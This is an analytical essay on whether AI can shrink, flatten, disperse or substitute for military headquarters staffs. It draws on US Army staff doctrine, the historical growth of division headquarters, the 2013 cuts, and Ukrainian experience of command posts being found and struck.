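# Using AI to shrink and flatten military headquarters staffs

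## What a military staff does and what it means to shrink one

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander. The commander and staff together form a headquarters, and the sites it works from in the field are its command posts. Staffs exist because no one person can take in everything that bears on a large operation. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe a staff as a way of dividing mental work, in which each part holds some of the information and gives the commander its judgement.

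Armies are under pressure to make these staffs smaller. In Ukraine, drones and artillery have destroyed large command posts, and AI systems can now draft many of the documents that staff officers spend their days writing. Some planners therefore propose using AI to do the work of the officers who would be cut. To judge that proposal, readers need to know something about what those officers do. The examples here come mainly from the US Army, which publishes its staff procedures in unusual detail.

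### The sections and the people in them

The US Army numbers its staff sections, and most NATO armies use much the same scheme. *FM 101-5*, the Army's 1997 staff manual, gave personnel the number 1, intelligence 2, operations 3 and logistics 4. Later manuals replaced it but kept these numbers, and section 5 now handles plans and section 6 communications. A letter before the number shows the size of the unit. The intelligence section is the G-2 in a division, which has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 soldiers under a general, and the S-2 in a battalion of several hundred. Each label can mean either the section or the officer who heads it.

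For a division that has to cross a river against an enemy on the far bank, the sections divide the problem roughly like this:

| Section | Field | What it has to work out for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| G-1 | Personnel | Strength of the assault units, likely casualties, replacements |
| G-2 | Intelligence | Enemy guns within range of the crossing sites, likely counterattacks |
| G-3 | Operations | Which units cross in what order, and who controls them |
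| G-4 | Logistics | Fuel, ammunition and recovery vehicles for both banks |
| G-5 | Plans | Candidate plans for the crossing and for what follows it |
| G-6 | Communications | Radio and data links across the water |

Specialists in narrower fields, such as engineering, air defence and military policing, work alongside the numbered sections. *Staff Positions* (2014), a summary of US Army staff duties, describes the chief of staff as the commander's principal staff officer, who directs the staff's work and supervises the heads of the main sections. In a US division, the chief of staff is normally a colonel and most section heads are lieutenant colonels. Majors do much of the formal planning. The more junior staff are captains, warrant officers (technical specialists who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers) and sergeants.

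Smaller units have younger staffs. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, warns that many battalion planners are young and inexperienced, and that even the officers who should be teaching them have seldom led the planning process. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a battlegroup, a mixed force of 600 to 1,200 troops, with a headquarters of ten to fifteen people. The commander has about twenty years' experience, but the intelligence officer may be a captain with only a few.

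A division also groups people from different sections into cells, according to how far ahead they look. The current operations cell controls today's fight, the future operations cell prepares the next one, and the plans cell works on the one after that. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a study of division planning in large-scale combat operations, reports that the Army authorises nine people for the plans cell and five for future operations, in divisions whose headquarters can have more than 580 posts. The planners are a tiny part of the staff and depend on the rest for nearly all their information.

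*Staff Integration for Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Manougian, 2025) describes a 1st Armored Division exercise in which the logistics section wanted a planner in all three of those cells but could spare only one. The future operations planners worked beside the artillery staff, and their plans sometimes favoured manoeuvre and firepower at the expense of everything else. When they needed other specialists, they had to assemble a team at short notice, and they often planned hastily without one. One of their most useful colleagues was a warrant officer, an Apache helicopter pilot whom the aviation brigade had sent as a liaison. He could tell them each day what the brigade was able to fly. Manougian concludes that the cells already have enough majors who know the planning process but lack expertise, which sergeants and warrant officers can supply.

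### The running estimate

Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated judgement of the situation and of what a plan would require in its own field. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, cites the Army's official definition, under which the estimate tracks whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the operations planned next are "supportable", meaning that the section has the people and equipment for them. The estimate contains facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activity and civilian considerations, and it should give conclusions and recommendations, with the risk attached to each.

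Villanueva and colleagues report that commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need because their staffs brief raw numbers instead of conclusions. In their example, if the facts are two, four and three, the commander needs to hear nine, and the officer needs to be able to show the working when someone asks. An engineer turns the number of serviceable bridge sections into an estimate by reporting that the division can build one bridge before Thursday but not two, and by recommending that it ask corps for more equipment.

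A staff must keep updating its estimate because conditions change. During a bridging test on the Ohio River, soldiers used flow models and information from the Army's civil engineers to predict that the water would rise by at most four feet in a day. It rose by nearly six feet overnight, and they nearly lost a crane to the river. The Center for Army Lessons Learned points out that the forecast was for a lock upstream rather than the test site, and that more rain fell than forecasters had predicted.

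### From mission to orders

The Army's standard method for turning a mission into orders is the military decision-making process. The Department of the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides it into seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. A course of action is a candidate plan that the staff develops and compares with others before the commander decides.

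Suppose a corps orders one of its divisions to cross a river and seize the far bank. On *receipt of the mission*, the division's chief of staff sets a timetable, the staff sections update their running estimates, and the G-3 sends the brigades a warning order so they can start preparing. A common rule of thumb gives the headquarters one third of the available time and the units below it two thirds.

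In *mission analysis* each section works out what the order demands in its own field. The G-2 plots the enemy's guns and reserves. The engineer compares the river's width and current with the bridging equipment on hand. The G-4 calculates how much fuel and ammunition the force will use once it is across. These estimates often show that the division cannot do the job alone. When the 1st Cavalry Division practised a crossing in an exercise called Operation Remagen Ready, it depended on engineers, military police and air defence units from outside the division. Its engineer planner, Major Bruce Leuthold, describes this reliance in Fort Leonard Wood's *Condition Checks Wet Gap Crossings* ("wet gap" is the Army's term for a river or similar obstacle).

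The plans cell then *develops courses of action*. One might put every bridge at a single site, while another might use two sites and send the first assault troops over by helicopter. The estimates limit the options, because a two-site plan won't work if the division has equipment for only one bridge.

In *course of action analysis*, the staff war-games each plan one move at a time against the enemy that the G-2 expects. This reveals how the sections depend on one another, and Leuthold's list of conditions gives an idea of how many such dependencies there are. Artillery must suppress the far bank, and smoke must have time to thicken, before the first boats leave. The assault troops must silence enemy fire on the far-bank objective before rafts start carrying vehicles, and by then air defence must cover the bridging companies and traffic control must be in place on the approach routes. Joining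 the rafts into a full bridge moves the force across faster but creates a stationary target. Two-way traffic, which the division needs for fuel, ammunition and medical support, has to wait until the threat of a counterattack is low. The division's staff sections drew up these checks together, and probably no single section could have written the whole list.

Staffs often skip course of action analysis. Divisions did none in most of the exercises that Harrell draws on. Their plans went from concept to published order, and units fought from documents that lacked the detail to coordinate them. Staffs usually cut corners because they are short of time, according to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook. Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days for all seven steps of the process.

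For the *comparison*, every section scores the surviving plans against the same criteria and recommends the one it can best support. The sections may well disagree. For example, the G-4 may want one site because it is easier to supply, while the G-2 prefers two because the enemy cannot shell both at once. The commander hears the recommendations and *approves* a plan, perhaps with changes. In *orders production*, each section writes its own part of the order, taking much of the text from its running estimate. Marine Corps University's *Refinement of Staff Estimates and Estimates of Supportability* teaches Marine planners that staff estimates become the first drafts of those parts.

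The plan then passes to the future operations cell, which breaks the day-by-day schedule into blocks of two to four hours and uses the latest estimates to replace assumptions with facts. Harrell sees a further benefit in the handover, because people new to a plan ask about things the original planners have stopped noticing.

### Four ways to change a staff

"Shrinking" or "streamlining" a headquarters can mean any of four changes, and a division could make any one of them without the others.

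Downsizing reduces the number of people on the staff. The division could cut its staff from 580 positions to 400 by removing some from every section, and still pass each plan through the same ranks, work from the same command posts and use no AI.

Flattening a staff removes layers of rank or review between the person who does the analysis and the commander. For example, the captain who tracks bridging equipment might report to the division engineer, who reports to the G-3, who briefs the commander. If the captain briefs the commander in person instead, the staff is flatter but still has 580 people.

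Dispersal spreads the staff over several sites. US divisions already divide theirs between a main command post and a rear one that handles supply, and Harrell recommends that the two exchange a planner so that the staff at each site know what the other is doing. Splitting the main command post into four or five small nodes would make the headquarters harder to destroy, but it would not cut any staff positions. It might add some, because a section that works in two places may need two specialists where it now needs one.

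Substitution means giving an AI system a task that a staff officer used to do. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes one candidate, an experimental program called COA-GPT that helps soldiers with planning. If the division's planners let such a program draft their courses of action and used the time saved to run the war game they had been skipping, they would have substituted AI for labour without cutting posts, removing a layer or moving any part of the headquarters.

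Most proposals combine these changes. Benjamin Jensen, a strategy scholar and Army reserve officer, argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* that AI can take over routine staff tasks, allowing smaller command posts that are harder to knock out. Richards and Arrington would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. They expect the smaller staff to disperse more easily, but warn that it may lack the depth to absorb the loss of a section chief or a network link. Combining the changes makes it hard to tell which one produced a result. If a small staff with AI plans faster than a large one without it, the cause may be the software, fewer reviewers or fewer meetings.

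### Field headquarters and administrative ones

The word "headquarters" covers two different kinds of organisation. A division headquarters directs combat, while the Army Staff in the Pentagon makes policy, prepares budgets and manages the Army as an institution. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) describes the daily work of the Pentagon's action officers, a job he has done. They make charts, write papers, deliver briefings and coordinate across offices. When a task arrives, someone assigns it to an officer, who analyses the problem and produces a paper or a briefing, and then someone follows it through.

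Much of that would look familiar in a division's plans cell, and the same software may help in both places, but the reasons for cutting and the dangers differ. A smaller Pentagon office saves money and shortens the chain of approvals, but it does not make anyone harder to hit with artillery. A field headquarters, as Richards and Arrington stress, has to use its software against an enemy who adapts, often with damaged or jammed communications, and its mistakes can kill people within hours. A percentage cut from the Army Staff is therefore a poor guide to how many people a division can spare.

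### Language models and AI agents

Most of the AI in these proposals is based on language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise reports and draft documents. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a series of steps using tools, with limited supervision. For the river crossing, a language model could turn the G-4's notes into the logistics part of the order. An agent could query the supply databases, calculate the fuel requirement, draft the text and repeat the job every hour.

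The US military already uses both. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose AI tools, has 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Richards and Arrington write that Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets.

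The essay on The Cove imagines an AI agent that has worked beside a battlegroup commander for years and disagrees with the intelligence officer, a young captain whom the commander has known for weeks or months. The essay calls it likely, "even inevitable", that decisions would drift towards the commander and the agent. An army might then conclude that it no longer needs the captain. The agent can replace the captain's written assessment, but the captain also forms a judgement independently of the agent, can keep working with a map and a radio when the network fails, and is learning skills needed to command a battlegroup fifteen years later. An army that cuts junior posts would need to work out which of these functions it would lose and which it could keep by other means.

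## How headquarters staffs grew and what earlier cuts achieved

The US Army's 1940 design for an infantry division allowed its headquarters 102 people. By 2009 the figure was 721. How far AI could reduce that number depends partly on why it grew. The Army's last big attempt to cut it, which began in 2013, also gives some idea of where the work goes when people leave.

### From Berthier to the modular division

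Louis-Alexandre Berthier was Napoleon's chief of staff from 1796 to 1814. Napoleon made the plans, and Berthier's headquarters turned them into written orders. Prussia, which Napoleon defeated in 1806, went further and built a permanent General Staff of specially trained officers. In peacetime they prepared for possible wars, and once a war began they advised field commanders. US divisions in the Civil War had very small staffs, and Army regulations did not set a standard structure for them until 1905. General John Pershing borrowed the numbered sections from the Europeans when he took US divisions to France in the First World War.

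The same war multiplied the number of headquarters. Britain expected to send six infantry divisions and one cavalry division to France, and it put corps commanders between them and the commander-in-chief, Sir John French. Before the end of 1914 it added another layer, the army, to manage the growing number of corps. French tried to delay this change, supposedly to save scarce trained staff officers, though the Western Front Association's *British Corps Commanders in the Great War* doubts that this was his real reason. The historian Simon Robbins notes that by the end of 1915 the British had to find commanders and staffs for forty divisions, nineteen corps and three armies in France alone.

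The size of a single headquarters is easiest to follow in the US Army, because each new division design set a number for it.

| Period | Division design | People in the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1917–18 | Infantry division | 164 |
| 1940 | Infantry division | 102 |
| 1950s | Atomic Field Army division (experimental) | 670 |
| 1956–60 | Pentomic division | 566 |
| 2009–14 | Modular division | 721 |
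| From 2016 | Modular division after cuts | 614, including 96 reservists |

Totals differ because people disagree about whom to include. The 721 were 513 people in the command posts and 208 in the battalion that supports them. *Command*, the historian Lawrence Freedman's 2019 review of Anthony King's book of the same name, puts a modern US division headquarters at up to 400 people, ten times the Second World War figure. Size also depends on the mission. The 3rd Infantry Division's headquarters took about 1,000 people to Iraq in 2007 and about 200 to Afghanistan in 2014. But both counts that go back to the 1940s show at least a sixfold rise, and in the Army's own designs most of it had happened by the end of the 1950s.

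### Why staffs grew

Staff size has had little to do with the number of soldiers in the division. In the First World War, 164 people ran a division of more than 27,000. The pentomic division of the 1950s had a headquarters of 566 but far fewer soldiers. *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century* (Kedzior 2000) puts its strength at about 13,500, while other accounts put it at 8,600.

The amount of work a division keeps for itself is a better guide to the size of its staff. The Army designed the pentomic division for a nuclear battlefield, replacing its regiments and battalions with five battle groups, each small enough for the division to survive losing one. This gave the division commander five main units to control instead of three. The battle groups were too small to handle much of their own supply and maintenance, so the division took on that work. Planners also expected nuclear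 strikes to disrupt the headquarters above the division, so they gave some of those headquarters' work to the division staff. Removing levels of command therefore enlarged the division staff. Kedzior adds that the missing levels and poor radios caused control problems throughout the division, and the Army dropped the design within a few years.

Armoured division headquarters staffs shrank in the Second World War. The Army gave each division two or three "combat commands", small headquarters that each took charge of whatever tanks, infantry and artillery a mission needed. The division headquarters then mainly decided which units went to which command, so it needed fewer staff.

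The US Army is again moving work up to higher headquarters. During the counterinsurgency wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, it fought mainly with self-sufficient brigades of about 4,000 soldiers. For a war against Russia or China, it wants the division to lead, according to a briefing from the National Guard's association (NGAUS, 2019). Breaking Defense's *The cloud, fiber optics and hiding in basements* (2023) reports that the Army is moving many functions, from artillery support to network technology, from brigades to divisions and corps. The generals in charge do not want the higher headquarters to grow as a result, but the experience of the pentomic division suggests that they will unless something else does part of the work.

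New functions added posts too. At the end of the First World War, a division typically had one air liaison officer and one intelligence liaison officer. Later designs gave both fields more people, and designs from the 1980s added air defence. The modular division needed staff for civil affairs, airspace management and work with foreign forces. It had also lost its permanent artillery, aviation and intelligence units, whose officers had helped at headquarters.

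Divisions also cover far more ground. King (2018), in *The Twenty-First Century General*, notes that a division on the Western Front held less than 3 kilometres of line, while one at the end of the Cold War held about 15. In 2003 the 1st Marine Division fought along a 90-mile (145-kilometre) column as it advanced on Baghdad. When a division is spread over a greater distance, its commander can see fewer of its units directly, and its headquarters has to plan further ahead.

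Some of the growth comes from staffing posts day and night, which takes at least two people per post. In *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* (2015), Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer who has studied command posts since about 2000, argues that a headquarters needs only a few people on shifts to run current operations, and that its planners can work a single shift. He asks why headquarters fighting insurgents kept a full staff through the night when very few insurgents did anything after dark.

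Armies also create staff posts because they have officers to put in them. Storr writes that the supply of staff officers rose as NATO expanded and coalitions took in more countries, and that headquarters grew to absorb them. According to Kedzior, a US Army committee that redesigned the infantry division in 1920 kept the brigade level partly because removing it would have abolished the brigadier generals' jobs. Hooker, a retired colonel, calculates in *The State of the US Army* (2026) that one US soldier in six is now an officer, compared with one in eleven in the Second World War. That ratio covers the whole Army, so it is only indirect evidence about division staffs. Hooker also thinks that large staffs make work for others because they demand constant reports from junior commanders.

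### Was the growth necessary?

Complaints about staff size are also old. In 1970 a British minister told Parliament that the staffs of the Army's home commands and districts included 602 officers (Hansard, 1970). An MP objected that many military authorities thought this far too many, and the minister replied that the workload was considerable. King and Storr have debated much the same question at greater length.

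King, a sociologist who has studied division headquarters from the inside, sides with the minister. He argues that twentieth-century generals fought large but fairly simple battles on narrow fronts and could make nearly all the decisions themselves with a small staff. Their successors have to combine air power, cyber operations, information campaigns, foreign contingents and civilian agencies, often under close political scrutiny. That requires more decisions than one person can make, so generals share them with deputies, subordinates and staff. King accepts that critics find the system slow and bureaucratic, but he sees no other way to coordinate so much.

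Storr rejects this. According to Roberts's *Land Power Library* review of his 2022 book *Something Rotten*, Storr argues that war has always been complex, and that much smaller headquarters coped with the complexity of both world wars. He thinks modern headquarters have more than doubled in size and produce worse plans more slowly. He appeals to Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project makes it later. Dividing a job among more people saves time, but the time spent keeping them informed grows faster. The number of possible pairs of people rises from 45 in a group of ten to 780 in a group of forty.

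His best examples concern approvals. The coalition's corps headquarters in Iraq once took six days to arrange the briefings needed for a brigadier general to approve a community project in Baghdad. On the fifth day someone noticed that a militia was already doing the same thing, and the staff dropped the plan. In Afghanistan, one head of plans worked up to 16 hours a day and issued as many as ten orders. Only about one in fifteen changed the task of even a single infantry section (roughly ten soldiers).

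These are anecdotes, and Storr has no controlled comparison of large and small staffs. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. When one British brigade headquarters performed badly in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army decided it had been too small and enlarged all its brigade headquarters. Storr blames poor training, which he says was made worse by the headquarters' recent expansion.

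King's case has gaps too. He describes twentieth-century staffs as very small, which fits 1940 but not the 1950s, when US designs put 566 or 670 people in a division headquarters, long before there were cyber operations to plan. Freedman asks whether King's cases are comparable, since a division commander in Bosnia in 1997 had to deal with politicians in a way that one on the Somme did not. King also writes that Iraq and Afghanistan have proven the new system, but the enemy in those wars could not shell a division's headquarters. Storr himself says that bloated staffs have seldom suffered for their faults, because Western coalitions have not met an opponent able to exploit them.

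Both men could be right about different posts. An airspace specialist adds knowledge the staff would otherwise lack, while a colonel who checks a major's work may add only delay. Freedman quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who admitted that his approval of targets was often a rubber stamp. He usually knew only what an officer had told him that morning, and his forces sometimes lost the target while waiting for his approval.

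Storr's remedy follows from this and differs sharply from most proposals for AI. According to Roberts, Storr would cut headquarters by about a quarter and give majors and captains back the responsibilities they once had. He would remove the senior layers, whose members, he says, often slow the work, make decisions their subordinates know are flawed, or tell the commander what he wants to hear. An army that used AI to replace captains but kept its colonels would do roughly the reverse. Storr is less concerned about losing other checks. He would scrap the war game in which a staff tests its plan, because he thinks a plan that needs one is too complicated. That may suit a simple attack, but a river crossing is harder to simplify because artillery, smoke, boats and bridges all depend on one another.

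### What earlier technology did to staffs

Before AI, people expected other technologies to reduce staff work. The telegraph, the railway and the radio let commanders control larger forces over longer distances, but this also gave commanders more to control. Freedman draws this lesson from Martin van Creveld's history *Command in War* (1985), which describes command as a continuous function covering food, health and supply as well as battle. On that view, each improvement in communications made command harder.

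In the 1990s the US Army deliberately tried to reduce personnel with Force XXI, its design for a digitised division. Planners cited better information technology as a reason to trim the division's support element. They also moved some functions, including fire support, up to corps, so part of the division's reduction was only a transfer to corps. The reduction did not last, and the modular design that followed had the largest headquarters in the table above.

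Storr thinks digital systems made matters worse. Even before they arrived, people said command posts would have to grow to support them. Word processors then made long orders easy to write, and AI may do the same. Fast networks let staffs paste in a superior's text when they should have summarised it. In the Falklands War of 1982, he writes, the British had to send messages in Morse code, which forced them to think about what subordinates needed to know. He also doubts that the new systems were much faster. In Normandy in 1944, with voice radio and well-practised drills, the Allies routinely brought the fire of up to twelve artillery battalions from three countries onto a target within five minutes.

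This evidence does not prove that computers enlarged staffs, because they spread through headquarters during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when command posts stayed in one place and did not need to be small enough to move. Storr himself attributes only part of the growth to computers. A safer conclusion is that the time they saved did not lead to smaller staffs. Hooker sees the same pattern but still expects AI to offer "clear opportunities" to trim administrative overhead.

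### The cuts that began in 2013

The Pentagon had tried to shrink its administrative headquarters long before the latest round of cuts began in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has followed these efforts for decades. According to GAO's *Defense Headquarters* (2015), authorised posts in the Army's secretariat and central staff rose by 60 per cent between 2001 and 2013, from 2,272 to 3,639. Officials attributed the growth to new responsibilities, reorganisations, and a decision to bring contractors' work in-house, which added posts for work that was already being done.

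Congress set legal limits on these staffs in the 1980s and 1990s, but the limits had not applied since 2002 and had been easy to get round before then. They did not cover the organisations that support the Army's central staff, which were almost three times its size. In 1997 GAO examined subordinate organisations that the Pentagon left out of its headquarters totals and found that three quarters of them did management or management support work.

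In July 2013 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered headquarters to cut their budgets by 20 per cent between 2015 and 2019. Under a memo obtained by POGO, a watchdog group, they were also to try to cut military and civilian staff by the same proportion. Hagel's own office planned to cut its budget by 20 per cent but its workforce by only 8 per cent, according to Stars and Stripes' *Hagel announces cuts to his own office*. Hagel said much of the saving would come from using fewer contractors (Federal News Network, 2013). At least on paper, then, the office was not moving staff work out to contractors. GAO could not check whether this was true across headquarters, because the Pentagon had no complete data on its contractors.

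The order applied only to "management headquarters", a category that included about a quarter of the headquarters staff at the commands described in GAO's *Shrinking DOD's Headquarters Could Mean Big Savings* (2015).

Congress later required savings of $10 billion from headquarters and administration between 2015 and 2019. The Pentagon reported $9.2 billion, but by its own internal assessment $5.3 billion of this was "not auditable", partly because nobody had established how much the offices were spending before the cuts. GAO's *Defense Efficiency Initiatives* (2018) also notes that the Pentagon's report gave savings of $5.3 billion in one passage and $8.25 billion in another for the same period. Officials told the auditors that they saw little value in correcting the old estimates. Some offices probably shrank, but the accounts cannot show how much work ended and how much moved elsewhere.

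The record for field headquarters is clearer. In August 2013 the Army's chief of staff ordered a study of 25 per cent cuts to headquarters, including those of divisions and corps. The final design cut a division headquarters by 28 per cent, from 721 full-time soldiers to 518, and added a detachment of 96 reservists to join it when it deployed. Counting the reservists, the cut was 15 per cent. Army Times' *These new Guard and Reserve units will deploy with active Army divisions* reports that the 1st Infantry Division's headquarters went to Iraq in late 2016 with about 100 soldiers from the Nebraska National Guard. This arrangement works best with plenty of warning, but the 101st Airborne Division had only 29 days to prepare for its deployment to Liberia in 2014.

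An Army breakdown of an earlier version of the design, from July 2014, shows what would happen to 221 full-time posts. Reservists would take over 128 of them, another 16 would move to other units, and only the remaining 77 would disappear. Those 77 included 22 posts in the communications section, two for operations research analysts, and all three on the red team, which looks for weaknesses in the staff's own plans. The Army listed the red team's workload as "redistributed", so the planners would presumably have had to challenge their own work.

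The Army learned little about how well the smaller staffs performed. In large training exercises during 2017, division headquarters routinely borrowed people from subordinate units, so the exercises did not show how the headquarters would have managed without the extra people.

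## How command posts are found and destroyed, and what this implies for staff size

The 2013 cuts were mainly meant to save money. The war in Ukraine has since given armies a different reason to want smaller headquarters, because modern sensors make a large command post easy to find and long-range weapons make it easy to hit. This is a strong argument for changing command posts but a weaker one for employing fewer staff officers, since an army can also protect a staff by spreading it out, putting it underground or moving it to the rear.

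### From a radio signal to a strike

An enemy can detect a command post in many ways. Its radios, Wi-Fi routers and phones emit signals that can be traced by taking bearings from several places. Its generators are hot and noisy. Its tents, antennas, parked vehicles and the tracks left by supply trucks are visible from the air. *The Graveyard of Command Posts* (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023) includes an image of the radio emissions of a US brigade training in the California desert, in which the brigade's command posts and supply sites show up as bright patches.

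An article in a Fort Leonard Wood bulletin sets out the usual sequence of an attack. Mobile receivers locate the command post by its signals, a drone confirms the target, and artillery fires before the commander can react. In advice that the Center for Army Lessons Learned (2024) passed on to US troops, Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces warn that the enemy often targets an area less than 15 minutes after a high-power radio transmits from it. Drone crews also look for the white antennas of Starlink, the satellite internet service. Ukrainian soldiers exploit this by painting pot lids white, running cables to them and setting them out as decoys to draw fire to places they choose.

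Units can hide some of the clues that reveal a command post. At a training area in Germany, one NATO aviation unit buried its generators' exhaust hoses and ran old-fashioned telephone lines between its command posts. It also banned phones with SIM cards from outside central Europe, which stand out from local traffic.

By August 2025, Russian forces were using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian command posts, radars, artillery and drone pilots. They struck what they found with artillery, rockets, glide bombs and small drones. The small drones were steered through fibre-optic cable, so radio jamming could not stop them. This account comes from *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), which the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, based on research with Ukrainian units.

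### What happened at Chornobaivka

The best-known case is Chornobaivka, a village with an airfield outside Kherson that Russian forces held for most of 2022. Beagle and colleagues, all US Army officers, write that over eight months Ukraine successfully attacked the headquarters of two Russian armies, an army corps, a division and a regiment, and their subordinate units, "over twenty-two separate times". They argue that the attacks crippled Russian planning west of the Dnipro river and eventually led to the Russian retreat.

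That number may well overstate the attacks on headquarters. A Ukrainian presidential adviser's public tally of attacks on Chornobaivka reached twenty-two on 29 May 2022, with a strike on an ammunition depot. Many of the earlier attacks hit helicopters and supplies. Ukrainian officials did report strikes on named command posts that August, including those of the 22nd Army Corps and the 49th Army, but these reports come from only one side.

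Satellite photographs confirm fires and wrecked aircraft at the airfield, but they cannot show who was inside a command post. In March 2022 Ukrainian officials said they had killed two Russian army commanders there, Andrey Mordvichev and Yakov Rezantsev. Mordvichev turned out to be alive. A Western security source confirmed Rezantsev's death, but Russian sources have not. It is also hard to say how much the strikes contributed to the retreat, because Ukraine was attacking Kherson's supply bridges at the same time and the Russian commander gave the lack of supplies as a reason for leaving.

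Russia's reaction is better evidence that the strikes did damage. After losing command sites in July 2022, it moved its major headquarters beyond the range of Ukraine's guided rockets, put them in hardened buildings and connected them through the Ukrainian civilian telephone network. It is unlikely to have accepted this inconvenience if the rockets had been missing. Some headquarters have since moved underground. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes Russian footage in which a commander says his brigade has dug kilometres of tunnels under about three metres of concrete, timber and earth.

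Western command posts may be vulnerable even if their armies avoid the mistakes the Russians made. Some Russian generals talked on easily traced civilian mobile phones, and poor communications forced others to travel close to the front. But Beagle and colleagues point out that a Russian command post destroyed in March 2022 had much the same layout of vehicles and tents as most American ones. US command posts also have even more equipment that emits radio waves than Russian ones do, according to Breaking Defense.

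### The Army's doctrine and the 4th Infantry Division

The US Army responded in 2026 with Army Doctrine Note 1-26, *Employing Command and Control Nodes*. According to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* (2026), the note calls it "suicidal" to use the large, static command posts of Iraq and Afghanistan against a modern enemy. *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), a video from the US military's media service, DVIDS, explains that the note would replace them with a network of smaller nodes. Leaders have to balance eight interdependent factors, including size, mobility, dispersion, positioning, hardening, redundancy and signature management (controlling the heat, noise and radio signals a node gives off).

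These factors often conflict. A bunker protects the staff but cannot move, and a node that moves often has less time to hide. Size here means the size of each node, not of the whole staff. Redundancy may require more people in total, because another node must be ready to take over.

In May 2026 DefenseScoop watched the 4th Infantry Division disperse its headquarters at Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado that also tested the Army's new command network, NGC2. A year earlier the division had fought from three large nodes, largely because that was where the satellite dishes were, according to its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis. With the dishes gone, the staff worked from many small nodes scattered over the plain and planned through chat, voice calls and shared digital maps.

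Major Dave Hickox, whose team passed targets to the division's air-ground centre, said his node took about 30 minutes to set up or take down. He did not know exactly where the centre was. He said that eight months earlier the idea of working out of sight of it would probably have given him a heart attack, but that it now made no difference.

New communications equipment made this dispersal possible, and DefenseScoop's account mentions no cut in staff. If anything, the new arrangement created work. The division's electronic warfare technicians wanted more soldiers and equipment to see which of their own signals an enemy might detect.

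The exercise was a better test of whether a scattered staff can work than of whether it can survive. DefenseScoop saw one drone in two days, and none of the dozen or so nodes and units it visited reported having its own drone defences. Hickox's node stood in plain view on open ground, a few hundred feet from a white water tower.

### Lynch's case for basements and tunnels

In *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts* (2026), Justin Lynch, a defence analyst who served in the Army, doubts that such nodes would last. He writes that even a single truck moving near the front in Ukraine is likely to be spotted. Unguided artillery has trouble hitting a moving vehicle, but attack drones do not. He told DefenseScoop that being able to leave in 30 minutes "isn't all that helpful" when an enemy with enough drones overhead can detect and strike a target in seconds. He thinks decoys and disguised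 signals help, but mostly by delaying discovery.

Lynch would rather hide command posts in ordinary civilian buildings or put them underground. In a town, a headquarters' signals and vehicles blend in with everyone else's. Putting a headquarters underground weakens its radio signature and protects it from drones, artillery and even missiles. The Ukrainian advice published by the Center for Army Lessons Learned is largely similar. It recommends basements in inconspicuous buildings and describes setting up or moving a command post as one of the most dangerous things a unit can do.

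Lynch admits that an enemy may eventually find a fixed site, especially if the local population is hostile, and that underground posts are harder to set up. The Ukrainian advice is also for battalions, whereas a US division's main command post has more than 200 people and would probably need several basements. The front in Ukraine has moved slowly for most of the war, but a division advancing quickly would have to keep finding new shelters.

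Lynch mainly wants to change training. Army training centres grade staffs on how well they plan, which is easiest in one big tent, and a simulated strike that put the staff out of action would waste a rare chance to practise. He would have evaluators fail any headquarters that the opposing force finds and can strike, however good its plans are. He would still split a headquarters among several buildings, but his proposal doesn't require a smaller staff.

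### From the threat to the number of staff

Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, argues in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield* (2023) that concentrating analysts at higher headquarters exposes them to long-range fire, so armies have to disperse them. He says dispersal "demands the automation of a significant proportion of headquarters tasks" and that AI would help smaller staffs to plan and to combine information. He warns that dispersal would also isolate teams and make it hard for a chief of staff to keep them to a common timetable.

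Dispersal plausibly leads to automation, because people who no longer share a tent need another way to pass information around. But software that replaces their conversations does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed, so the case for a smaller staff needs a further reason.

A simple calculation shows what dispersal and downsizing each achieve. Suppose that a headquarters has 200 people, that the enemy has a 30 per cent chance of destroying each site during a battle, independently of the other sites, and that everyone at a destroyed site becomes a casualty.

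| Arrangement | Chance of losing every site | Chance of losing at least one | Average casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 200 people | 30% | 30% | 60 |
| One site, 120 people | 30% | 30% | 36 |
| Three sites, 200 people in total | 2.7% | 66% | 60 |
| Three sites, 200 people in total, each site harder to find (20% risk) | 0.8% | 49% | 40 |

With three sites, the chance of losing all of them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. The chance that all three survive is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the headquarters loses at least one site about 66 per cent of the time. Dispersal makes total loss much less likely without cutting staff, but on average it saves no lives unless the smaller sites are harder to find or hit. If the staff is cut to 120 and kept in one place, fewer people die, but the division loses its headquarters just as often as it would with a larger staff at a single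 site.

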